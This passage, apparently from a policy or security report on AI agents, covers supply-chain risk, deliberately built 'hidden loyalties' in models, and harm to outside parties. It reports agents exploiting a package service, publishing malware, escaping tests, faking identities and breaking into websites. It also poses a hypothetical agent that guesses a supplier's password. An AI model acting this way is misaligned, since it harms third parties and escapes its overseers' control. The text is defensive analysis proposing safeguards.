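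Security writers tend to look for the problem in the components. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion piece by Mario Vuksan, argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain. That is a fair description of the route, but in some cases the model itself attacked the supply chain. OpenAI's agents chose to exploit the service that supplied their packages, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. A framework that checks only for bad packages entering an agent would have missed the source of the harm in both cases.

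The Australian Cyber Security Centre comes close to addressing hidden loyalties when it warns that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language model at their core, but its example is an outside attack, a phishing email that contains malicious prompts. The Five Eyes guidance advises developers to reward security as well as performance during training. That may reduce accidental flaws, but it won't deter a supplier that wants a hidden loyalty in its model.

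A buyer has few ways to investigate any of this. The manufacturer can't inspect the training data or repeat the training, so regulators and developers are in a much better position to act. Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence write a reporting standard under which developers would disclose how much of their research, review and decision-making they have delegated to agents.

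The manufacturer could still have a model from a second supplier check large payments. The second model is unlikely to share a loyalty that was deliberately built into the first, although it may make some of the same unintentional errors. Payment limits also restrict a disloyal model, provided its supplier doesn't control the software that enforces them.

### Harm to outsiders

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, but it had to find and remove the intruders, which took three days according to Cyber Magazine (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes other incidents from that summer, disclosed on a single day in August. They include one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

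A company that uses an agent can limit its permissions or switch it off. An outsider can do neither and may not know whose agent it is. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs normally stay within that organisation. Victims can therefore see what an agent did to their systems but not the records of its instructions and reasoning, so they depend on the operator's account, which may change. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies said in September that incidents had gone further than they first disclosed.

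Most threat models start with what the deploying organisation stands to lose, so they can miss harm its agents do to others. Suppose a supplier emails a manufacturer's invoice agent about a change of bank account. To confirm the change, the agent guesses the password to the supplier's customer portal and logs in. It then pays the right company the right amount. The manufacturer has lost nothing and its payment controls have worked, but its agent has broken into the supplier's system.

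Frameworks mention harm to outsiders only in passing. ATLAS has a technique called "External Harms", which includes harm to users and the public, but only when an adversary causes it. SC World reports that OWASP lists "cross-tenant spread", where a failure reaches other customers of the same service, among the symptoms of cascading failures. A break-in at a supplier with its own separate system would not count, because the supplier isn't a tenant.

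The October practices do more, since they call for operators to work with affected parties and notify the government. The draft SAFE guidelines would also require members to report unauthorised entry into a third party's systems. Both mainly cover what happens after a break-in.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that US agencies' ten incident response practices for rogue AI agents leave victims "dangerously exposed". The article, published by TechRadar on 3 December, is a security industry opinion piece, not a study of how victims fared. The practices include a step on affected parties, so the criticism is stronger if it means that victims can't rely on that step than if it means that the agencies forgot them altogether. The practices are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices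 for Rogue AI Agents*, so a victim can't compel an operator to follow them.

Voluntary guidance also leaves companies with too little reason to protect outsiders. Suppose a network control costs a manufacturer €20,000 a year and would reduce its own expected losses by €5,000 and its suppliers' by €40,000. The control would save more than it costs overall, but a manufacturer that counts only its own losses won't buy it.

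A framework could include several protections for outsiders. The threat model could list other companies' systems among the things to protect, and the company could restrict its agent to outside systems whose owners have agreed to its access. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents identify themselves in their web requests, so the supplier would know whom to call. The manufacturer's network should add this identification, because an agent that guesses passwords might also omit it. After an incident, the operator could notify the victim and share the relevant logs. Deciding who pays for the repairs is harder, and a security framework is probably the wrong place to do it.

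Legislators and courts have the strongest claim to settle that question, because a law can give a company's supplier a right to compensation or evidence, which a document the company adopts voluntarily can't. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also argues for looking beyond the individual company, because interactions between organisations' agents create risks that no single organisation can fully see or control. However, Reid and colleagues warn that legal remedies work at human speed and that the company whose agent acted often can't reverse the action by itself. A list of permitted outside systems would stop the invoice agent from reaching the supplier's portal in the first place.
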